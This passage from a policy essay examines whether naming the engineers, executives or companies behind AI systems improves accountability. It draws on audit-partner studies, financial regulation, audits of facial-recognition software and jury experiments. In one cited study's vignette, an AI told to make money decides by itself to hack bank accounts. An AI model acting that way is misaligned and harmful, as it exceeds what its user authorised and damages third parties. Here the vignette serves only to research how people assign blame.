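Vetting would probably stop most harassers. But an agency that held all the names would be an obvious target for foreign intelligence services, so it would be safer for companies to keep the names and release them only when the agency approved a request. Deciding which requests to approve would also be hard. The translator would normally claim compensation from a company, not from its employee, and a court can already order B to identify witnesses. Journalists might gain the most from the agency, but their requests would be among the hardest to judge.

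### The engineer as scapegoat

Engineers, like pilots, can end up in a moral crumple zone. Suppose Novak had warned B's product manager about the missing self-employed borrowers, and the manager had refused to delay the release because Bank D was waiting. A label that named Novak would lead users to blame the one person who had objected.

Companies have tried to shift blame to engineers before. In October 2015 Volkswagen's American chief executive told Congress that "a couple of software engineers" were responsible for the software used to cheat on emissions tests. Prosecutors later charged senior managers as well, including Volkswagen's former chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, who denied wrongdoing.

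It would be fairer to name whoever had the power to decide. *Putting AI Ethics into Practice* (2022), a model for governing AI inside organisations, recommends that every AI system have an owner who understands it and has enough authority and resources to keep its risks at a level the organisation accepts. Algorithms bought from a supplier should have an owner too, so D would need one for B's model. At B, the product manager would qualify as an owner, but Novak would not.

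There are at least three ways to name individuals, and they would pick out different people at B:

| Scheme | Person named | Who learns the name | What could happen to that person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public credits | The engineers and designers who built the model | Anyone | Praise or harassment, but no formal penalty |
| Accountable officer | The executive in charge of the lending model | A regulator | Questioning, a fine or a ban from similar jobs |
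| Professional signature | A licensed engineer who approved the release | Whoever receives the signed document | Loss of the licence, and possibly a lawsuit |

### Britain's Senior Managers Regime

British finance has the best-developed system of accountable officers. After the 2008 financial crisis, a parliamentary commission found that senior bankers had avoided responsibility by pleading ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. The Senior Managers Regime, which has covered banks since 2016 and most other financial firms since 2019, makes both excuses harder to use:

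1. A bank submits the names of the people it wants in its most senior jobs, and a regulator must approve each of them.
2. Each manager has a written statement of responsibilities. A bank must also keep a map of how these fit together, which makes it easier to spot an area that nobody is in charge of.
3. If the bank breaks a rule, the regulator can see which manager was responsible for that part of the business.
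4. The regulator can fine or ban the manager if it proves that he or she did not take reasonable steps to prevent the breach.

Parliament had first wanted managers to prove their own innocence, but it dropped that rule before it took effect.

The British bank TSB had a relationship with a supplier much like D's with B. In April 2018 TSB moved its customers to a new computer platform run by the supplier, and many of them could not use their accounts properly. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. In 2023 they also fined its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to ensure that the bank supervised the supplier adequately. If D were a British bank, the regulator could ask one of its executives what she had done to check B's model before letting it refuse customers.

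The regime doesn't cover B, which is a software supplier. It also isn't designed to help the translator directly. She could look up D's approved managers in a public register, but the statements of responsibilities are not in it, so she might not be able to tell which manager answered for the lending app. (British government records on algorithms do roughly the opposite and give the accountable person's role.)

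There is little evidence on whether the regime has made banks behave better. In a 2020 evaluation by one of the regulators, nearly all the firms surveyed reported better behaviour, but firms have an incentive to tell their regulator that. Regulators have fined few managers so far.

### Commitment 8 of the EU code

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI has a milder version of this idea. The relevant chapter covers only models that pose a systemic risk, meaning that they could cause harm on a very large scale. Commitment 8 concerns who inside the company manages that risk. In its October 2026 report on the commitment, the European Commission identifies four responsibilities that a company must define and allocate. Under the code, they work roughly as follows:

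- **Risk oversight** belongs to a board committee or an independent body, which supervises how the company manages the risk.
- **Risk ownership** belongs to executives who run activities that create the risk, such as the head of research.
- **Risk support and monitoring** belongs to an executive who does not run those activities, such as a chief risk officer.
- **Risk assurance** belongs to someone such as the head of internal audit, who checks whether the arrangements work and reports to the board.

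This division gives some protection against scapegoating, because the executive who wants to release a model is not the only one who judges whether it is safe. The company must also promote a healthy risk culture and give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power to do their jobs, which for a risk owner can include testing a model.

The company has to describe in its safety framework how it allocates responsibilities. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from an organisation that evaluates AI models, includes a section for this. The report focuses on the four responsibilities because companies most need clarification on them, and it includes a detailed checklist.

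Commitment 8 is much weaker than the British regime. No regulator approves the people concerned, and the commitment doesn't create personal fines or require their names to be made public. It would cover Lab A only if A had one of the most advanced models, and it isn't about harms like a wrongly refused loan.

### Professional signatures

In some professions a named person must approve the work before anyone may use it. American states require a licensed engineer to sign and seal the plans for many buildings. In 1981 two suspended walkways in a Kansas City hotel collapsed and killed 114 people. A change to the design of the supporting rods had doubled the load on a crucial connection. The engineer whose seal was on the drawings had not checked that connection himself, but Missouri revoked his licence and the project engineer's.

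A signature requirement gives the engineer power as well as risk. If B had needed a licensed engineer's signature to sell its model, Novak could have refused to sign, and the product manager could not simply have overruled the refusal.

But this depends on a licensed profession with agreed standards, which AI development doesn't have. American licensing boards introduced an exam for software engineers in 2013 and dropped it in 2019, after only 81 people had taken it. It is also unclear what the signature on a model would certify. An engineer could reasonably certify that B had tested the model on the main groups of borrowers, but not that the model would never refuse a good borrower.

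### What happened when auditors had to give their names

Auditing provides the closest natural experiment. Large companies must have an outside accounting firm check their accounts, and one partner of that firm leads the work. The firm's name was already on the audit report when several countries began to require the partner's name too. Researchers could therefore study the effect of naming a person as well as a company.

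In Britain, partners have had to sign audit reports in their own names for financial years ending in April 2009 or later. *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature* (Carcello and Li, 2013) compared British companies' audits in the years before and after the change, using American and other European companies as controls. Audit quality and audit fees both rose.

One of their measures was discretionary accruals. Accruals are the parts of a company's profit that haven't yet turned into cash, and many rest on estimates, such as how many customers will fail to pay. Discretionary accruals are what remains after subtracting the accruals that a statistical model predicts from the company's business. Large ones may be a sign that managers are adjusting the profit figure and the auditor is letting them. British companies' discretionary accruals fell by 0.041 relative to the controls,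 or about 4% of their assets if measured on the usual scale.

*Does the Requirement of an Engagement Partner Signature Improve Financial Analysts' Information* (2017) gives some support to the British result, using a different measure. It found that more financial analysts followed British companies after the change, relative to companies in three countries that already required signatures. But *Audit Quality Effects of an Individual Audit Engagement Partner Signature Mandate* (Blay, Notbohm and colleagues, 2014), which studied the Netherlands with Britain as the comparison, found no substantial change in audit quality after Dutch partners had to sign.

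The American rule took effect on 31 January 2017. Cunningham, Li and colleagues (2019), in *What's in a Name?*, studied its first year, using between about 2,200 and 3,200 companies depending on the measure. (Chan Li co-wrote both this study and the British one.) A simple comparison with the previous year showed improvement on some measures, including lower discretionary accruals. To find out whether the rule was the cause, they subtracted the change in a control group:

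Effect of naming = (newly named, after − before) − (control group, after − before)

Suppose discretionary accruals fell from 0.070 to 0.064 among companies whose auditors were newly named, and from 0.068 to 0.063 in the control group. The first group improved by 0.006, but naming could explain only 0.001 of that.

One control group was large companies that had already named their audit partner at shareholder meetings and kept the recordings or transcripts online. The other was companies whose audit reports came out just before the rule began. With these controls, eight of nine measures of audit quality showed no significant effect. The exception was that companies reported bad news in their earnings sooner. Audit fees rose by about 4% relative to the companies that had already named their partners, but not relative to the other control group.

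The lack of a statistically significant result doesn't rule out a real American effect, but any improvement in discretionary accruals was probably less than half the British one. The 95% confidence interval for the comparison with companies that had already named their partners ran from −0.019 to 0.014. Accruals fell among companies with weak internal controls and among those at high risk of lawsuits. Naming partners may matter more at such companies, but the researchers tested many subgroups, and these results did not hold across all their measures.

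The choice of control group probably explains some of the disagreement among American studies. *Audit partner identification and characteristics* (Burke, Hoitash and Hoitash, 2019) found higher audit quality, higher fees and faster audits in the first year. But Cunningham and colleagues point out that an early version of that study compared the same companies before and after the rule, without a control group.

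### Why Britain and America may differ

British audit partners sign the audit report. In America, the firm signs it, and the partner's name goes into a separate form on the regulator's website up to 35 days after the report is filed. A member of the regulator's board called this a compromise, because he thought signing the report would make partners feel more responsible than being named in a form. Investors might also never look at the form. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Investors Care Who Led the Audit?* (2024) notes that early research found no significant market reaction when the forms came out.

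Signing can't be the whole explanation, because Dutch partners signed too. American auditors already faced a strict regulator and a serious risk of lawsuits before the rule, so there may have been little carelessness left for naming to reduce. The accounting firms made this argument when they opposed the rule, and the results are consistent with it. The British study also covered the aftermath of the financial crisis, when auditors had other reasons to be careful. Its foreign control groups help but may not fully correct for this, since the crisis affected some countries more than others.

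Naming individuals can also have drawbacks. *U.S. Audit partner identification and auditor reporting* (2022) found that after the American rule, auditors warned more often that a company might not survive, but more of those warnings were false alarms. Deng, Kim and Ye's *Audit Partner Identification, Assignment, and the Labor Market for Audit Talent* uses a mathematical model to show how a firm might deliberately assign its partners badly so that rivals don't notice the best ones and hire them. B might likewise keep its best engineer off a project that would make her famous.

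Secrecy can hurt innocent people too. In 2017 the accounting firm KPMG dismissed partners over the use of leaked information about which of its audits the regulator planned to inspect. *Is Audit Partner Identification Useful?* (2023) explains that because KPMG withheld their names, investors could not tell whether a company's audit partner had been dismissed or had simply rotated off the job.

### From auditors to AI developers

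An audit partner leads the work, follows published standards and can refuse to sign. An executive in charge of B's lending model could have similar power, but Novak doesn't. The audit studies are therefore poor evidence for publishing the names of ordinary engineers.

The comparison with auditors is loose even for executives. AI companies face much less inspection than American auditors do, which leaves more room for improvement, but naming someone deters less when nobody checks the work. A bad audit may be discovered when a company has to correct its accounts, while a wrongly refused borrower may never learn of the mistake. The false alarms suggest a particular risk in lending. If D's executive had to answer personally for bad loans but not for wrong refusals, she might tell B to make its model more cautious, and even more self-employed people would be refused.

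A reasonable rule would require B to give a regulator the name of one executive who can stop the sale of the model. That executive would sign a statement listing the groups of borrowers B had tested it on. The engineers' names would stay in B's records, where a court could obtain them. The British results give some reason to require a personal signature, but the Dutch and American results suggest that the signature alone may not achieve much.

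## Does naming a company change what it does or how people judge it?

Investors already knew the audit firm's name when the audit-partner rules added a person's name. The best-known study of naming in AI is about whole companies and dates from 2019, before the current chatbots existed.

### What companies did after an audit named them

*Gender Shades*, published by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru in 2018, audited commercial software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. It named three companies, IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese firm Megvii, whose software did worst on darker-skinned women. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) retested the companies' software in August 2018, using the same photographs.

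All three companies released new versions within seven months of the audit. Their error rates for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points, and their overall error rates fell by 5.7 to 8.3 points. Raji and Buolamwini also tested two companies that the first audit had not covered. Amazon's software misclassified 31.4% of the darker-skinned women, and Kairos's misclassified 22.5%.

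This fits the idea that naming works, but the comparison is weak. Nobody chose at random which companies to name, so the three may have differed from the other two in ways that also affected how fast they improved. There is also no earlier measurement for Amazon and Kairos. If Amazon's error rate had been 50% a year before, it too would have improved by almost 20 points without being named. The audit also showed each company which group its software was failing, which a name on a product label doesn't do.

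The case is a little stronger because Amazon released its own update after the 2019 study named it. But *Saving Face* (2020) found that Amazon and Microsoft had their smallest gaps between groups on gender classification, the task for which auditors had publicly criticised them. Public audits may therefore lead companies to fix only what the auditors tested. If an auditor named Firm B for refusing self-employed borrowers, B might correct that error and leave a similar one affecting people with foreign income.

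*Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) recounts a similar case at Twitter. Outside researchers and the company's own staff found that its photo-cropping software favoured white faces, and Twitter stopped using it for most previews. People already knew the software was Twitter's, so the new information was the evidence of bias.

Newer evidence on developers of large models is harder to interpret. Their average score in the Foundation Model Transparency Index rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, partly because companies began submitting their own reports, then fell to about 41 in 2025 under stricter criteria. The scores don't show a lasting improvement, but there is no way to tell from them what the companies would have disclosed without the index.

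### How people divide the blame

Publicly naming a company does less to make it careful if people blame someone else for its failures. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 Americans to act as jurors. Each read two of four stories about harm involving generative AI, such as a faked kidnapping or deleted business data, and divided the fault among the victim, the AI's user, the company that deployed it and the AI itself. Of the 190 jurors who passed the attention checks on both stories, 36% gave the AI some of the fault in at least one story.

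The researchers then told the jurors that an AI system cannot legally be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again. One juror had first given 10% to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. If the three remaining shares had grown in proportion, the deployer's would have risen to about 47%, but the juror cut it to 30% and gave 25% to the victim and 45% to the user. Under a common American rule that reduces compensation by the victim's share of the fault, a victim who had lost $100,000 would receive $75,000, instead of about $88,000 under the proportional split.

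In 73% of the 97 verdicts that had blamed the AI, some of the AI's share went to the victim or the user instead of the deployer. By the fairer standard of proportional growth, the deployer's share fell short in 27%. No comparison group divided the fault twice without the legal instruction, so some jurors may simply have changed their minds. The experiment also treats the deployer and the developer as one party, so it can't show how a jury would divide the fault between Bank D and B.

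*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) included a separate developer in one of its experiments. In the basic story, a user asks an AI to make money, and the AI decides by itself to hack bank accounts. Fifty British and American participants rated the AI's blame at 78 out of 100 and the user's at 45, a standardised difference of 0.66 (by convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large). In a second experiment, participants who read that the user had ordered the hacking rated the user's blame at 87 and the AI's at 47.

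For another 159 participants, the story included a developer that had either skipped safety tests or ignored their results. They saw the developer as a major cause of the loss, even though it was only distantly connected to the hacking. Compared with the second experiment, adding the developer made participants hold the user less responsible but hardly changed how responsible they held the AI. The story also said what the developer had done wrong, so this wasn't a test of naming alone.

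Carro and Lagnado told 160 people that the AI had two parts, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. When the AI had chosen to hack, the user's blame was 28, compared with 50 when the story described a single AI. A label that lists several models might likewise make D seem less responsible, although the user in the story was an individual, not a bank.

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) found that participants held a person more responsible if the person's teammate was an AI than if it was another human, so people don't always blame the machine. The suggested reason is that people see the human as the only team member with real moral discretion. A clerk whom D had hired to approve B's recommendations might therefore be held more responsible than if a human had made the recommendations.

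### Does a human-like AI protect the company?

Companies often give their AI products human names and describe them as thinking or deciding. The research overview *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that companies could escape blame by attributing failures to an AI "agent", but adds that the effects of human-like descriptions still need controlled and long-term studies.

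The evidence is mixed. Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, asked 180 people to divide responsibility for incidents based on real events, such as photo software that labelled Black people as gorillas. On average they gave programmers 40%, the company 35%, the government 17% and the AI 8%. They also rated how much of a mind the AI had on a seven-point scale. Each extra point went with 3.8 percentage points more responsibility for the AI and about 3 points less for the company. These are correlations, so people who wanted to blame the AI may have been readier to see a mind in it. Joo then ran experiments in which some participants read about an AI with a name, an age and hobbies, and concluded that seeing a mind in an AI increases the blame it gets.

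Wording alone seems to matter less. Petersen and Almor (2025), in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, gave 122 students a story about "Dr. A.I.", a chatbot whose dangerous cold remedy put people in hospital. In the first version the chatbot "made an error", while the second presented it as a tool that a company had created. On average, the students rated the company's responsibility almost the same in both, at 72 out of 100 in the first version and 69 in the second. In a statistical model that also included their experience with AI, the first version did reduce the company's responsibility (p = 0.036). This is weak evidence of an effect, because the simple averages differ slightly in the opposite direction.

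Giving an AI human features can even hurt the company. In consumer experiments reported in *When Algorithms Fail* (Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi, 2021), people forgave a brand more easily for an algorithm's mistake than for a human's, but this leniency shrank if the algorithm seemed human. Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi measured reactions to the brand, while Joo measured how people divided responsibility, so both results could be right. If D called its lending model "Laura", the translator might blame Laura a little and still think worse of the bank.

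No published experiment seems to have tested whether naming the company shifts blame back to it by showing people the same human-like AI with and without its maker's name. Petersen and Almor named the company in both versions of their story. The nearest evidence is Carro and Lagnado's finding that people blamed the AI about as much after a developer entered the story, which suggests that naming the company would not shift much blame by itself.

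### Do users trust a model differently when they know its origin?

Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026), in *The persuasive power of large language models*, tested how a chatbot's stated nationality affected 403 American adults. Participants read about a new chatbot, either "DiscoveryAI" from an American company or "ZhengheAI" from a Chinese one. They then debated with it for three rounds about either government surveillance or whether social media makes people stupid. Both chatbots were really OpenAI's GPT-4o, instructed to argue against whatever the participant believed.

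Before the debate, participants trusted the Chinese chatbot's honesty and good intentions less (a standardised difference of 0.26), but considered the two chatbots equally competent. The debate moved people's opinions by about 10 points out of 100 towards the chatbot's side, and the label made no detectable difference to this shift. The researchers could rule out a standardised difference in persuasion larger than 0.28. Afterwards, participants rated the two chatbots as about equally objective.

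The label changed what people thought of the chatbot but not how much it influenced them, which is a problem for the argument that users need a maker's name to judge how far to trust a model. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Participants discussed a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot that tended to flatter them. Labels that warned about the flattery or its effects slightly reduced trust (standardised differences of 0.11 to 0.18) but had little effect on how far people followed the chatbot's advice. A label saying only that the chatbot was an AI had no detectable effect.

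A specific warning can sometimes affect people more than a company's name does, but it also gives them much more information. In a large American survey experiment, telling people about a chatbot's possible political bias before they talked to it made it less persuasive. The most effective message reduced persuasion by about 28%.

Liu and colleagues assigned each participant a chatbot, so their study did not measure whether people would choose one over the other. Surveys suggest that a model's origin matters to people's preferences. In an international poll by the research firm Public First, reported by The Next Web, people trusted models from their own country most. Japan was the most trusted source overall, just ahead of the United States, while China drew both strong trust and strong distrust. These answers may not predict which chatbots people actually use.

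### Do people notice and understand the label?

A name can't affect people who don't notice it. Liu and colleagues excluded 40 of their 443 initial participants, or 9%, for failing to recall the chatbot's name or country, even though they had read a paragraph that mentioned both several times and were tested minutes after the conversation. Many more people would probably miss a line at the bottom of a banking app. Because of the exclusion, the results also describe only people who remembered the label.

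Labels that describe a shared role may be harder to understand. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), participants read comments labeled as written by a human, an AI or a combination of the two. 82% correctly identified the label they had seen, but some confused text written by an AI with human help with text written by a human with AI help. "Model by Lab A, adapted by B" makes a similar distinction between two less familiar parties. No published experiment seems to have tested whether ordinary users understand such a line or can tell from it where to complain.

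### Information or prejudice?

The drop in trust that Liu and colleagues found looks like prejudice in one respect, because the two chatbots were the same model and participants had only an invented company name and a country to go on. Some initial suspicion was not necessarily unreasonable, though, since some Chinese models do favour official positions on politics. A better test of whether a name informs people is whether it helps them trust good answers more and bad answers less. Liu and colleagues could not test this because answer quality did not depend on the label.

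Knowing a model's origin can also be useful for reasons unrelated to the quality of its answers. Melbourne Asia Review's *Which AI do you trust?* quotes an office worker in Shanghai who prefers Doubao, a Chinese chatbot, partly because her data stays in China and she can seek protection there as a citizen if something goes wrong. She is right that it is usually easier to pursue a complaint against a company in one's own country, though national loyalty may also influence her. The translator could likewise use B's registered country to work out which regulator or court might help her.

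### Do named companies answer for harm?

*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) analyzes 962 cases in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of news reports about harm involving AI. The database records the alleged developer and deployer of each system. Both were known in 71.5% of cases and neither in 9.4%. Four-fifths of the cases where neither was known involved deepfakes. The developer was harder to identify when people encountered the AI while doing something else, such as applying for a job, and was unknown in 32% of those cases.

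Richards and colleagues conclude that incidents are no more likely to get a response when the responsible party is known. Of the 48 incidents with a recorded response, 33% involved one organisation that was both developer and deployer, compared with 45% of all incidents. In 29% of the 48, both the developer and the deployer were unknown, compared with 9.4% of all incidents.

These figures don't show that anonymity improves accountability. The database's editors meant to record replies from the companies involved, but only 5 of the 163 reports they tagged as responses were official statements that a company had volunteered. Many of the others recorded what victims, schools and politicians did. For example, after fake nude images of pupils circulated at a New Jersey high school, parents organised and lawmakers proposed new legislation. People demanded new rules partly because they had nobody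 to hold responsible.

The individual cases are more informative than the percentages. When Microsoft's chatbot Tay posted racist messages in 2016, everyone knew whose it was, and the company responded with a blog post. When Microsoft harmed an organisation in a later incident, it opened an official investigation within a month. In seven incidents that drew a response, a single organisation both developed and deployed the system that harmed its users. Public authorities held the organisation to account in three of them, including under existing trading and data laws. The other four mostly led to weak responses, such as a statement or the temporary removal of a feature.

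Named companies can also point to each other. After a hospital's sepsis predictions proved much less accurate than advertised, the developer's spokesperson said customers could adjust the model themselves. Richards and colleagues found no responses from large technology companies when another business had deployed their language models. If A in the loan example is a large company, it is in roughly the same position, which suggests that printing A's name would not get the translator an answer.

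The database is a poor sample of AI harms. Seven contributors submitted more than 70% of its incidents, according to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025), and most of the incidents concern American companies' systems. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) acknowledges that some uncertainty about incidents is unavoidable. An "unknown" developer may be one that a journalist did not mention. The database could also omit a hidden supplier without anyone noticing. If a newspaper reported the translator's refusal without discovering B, an editor might list D as both deployer and developer, and the case would count as one in which every company was known.

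Counting lawsuits would similarly not show how often a missing company name prevents one. Moffatt could win against Air Canada, and Mobley could sue Workday, because each knew which company to sue. People who gave up because they could not find a defendant don't appear in court records.

### An experiment with refused borrowers

The most important missing study would test whether a supplier's name helps people get a wrong decision corrected. A large lender that uses an outside model could run it by randomly sending refused applicants one of three notices:

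1. The bank's name and its address for complaints.
2. The same, with the names of the supplier and the base model's developer and a few words on what each did.
3. The same as the second notice, with a sentence telling the applicant to complain to the bank, which must reply whoever was at fault.

Comparing the first two notices would show the effect of adding the names, and comparing the last two would show whether people also need to know where to send a complaint. Independent reviewers who did not know which notice an applicant had received would check every refusal for errors. The main result would be the share of wrongly refused applicants whose own complaints got the decision corrected within 60 days. The bank would then correct the remaining errors so nobody permanently lost a loan because of the study.

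Suppose 10% of wrongly refused applicants get a correction after the first notice, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 15%. At the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about 7.84 × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.85) / 0.05² ≈ 680 wrongly refused people. If one refusal in ten is wrong, each group needs about 6,800 refusals, or just over 20,000 across all three groups. A large bank could manage this, but checking that many files would be expensive.

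The same data could help show whether the names inform people or trigger prejudice. If the names led to more complaints only from wrongly refused applicants, they would be helping people recognise mistakes. If complaints rose equally among correctly refused applicants, people might only be reacting to an unfamiliar or foreign company. In a short survey a week later, applicants could say who had made the decision, who had supplied the model and whom they blamed.
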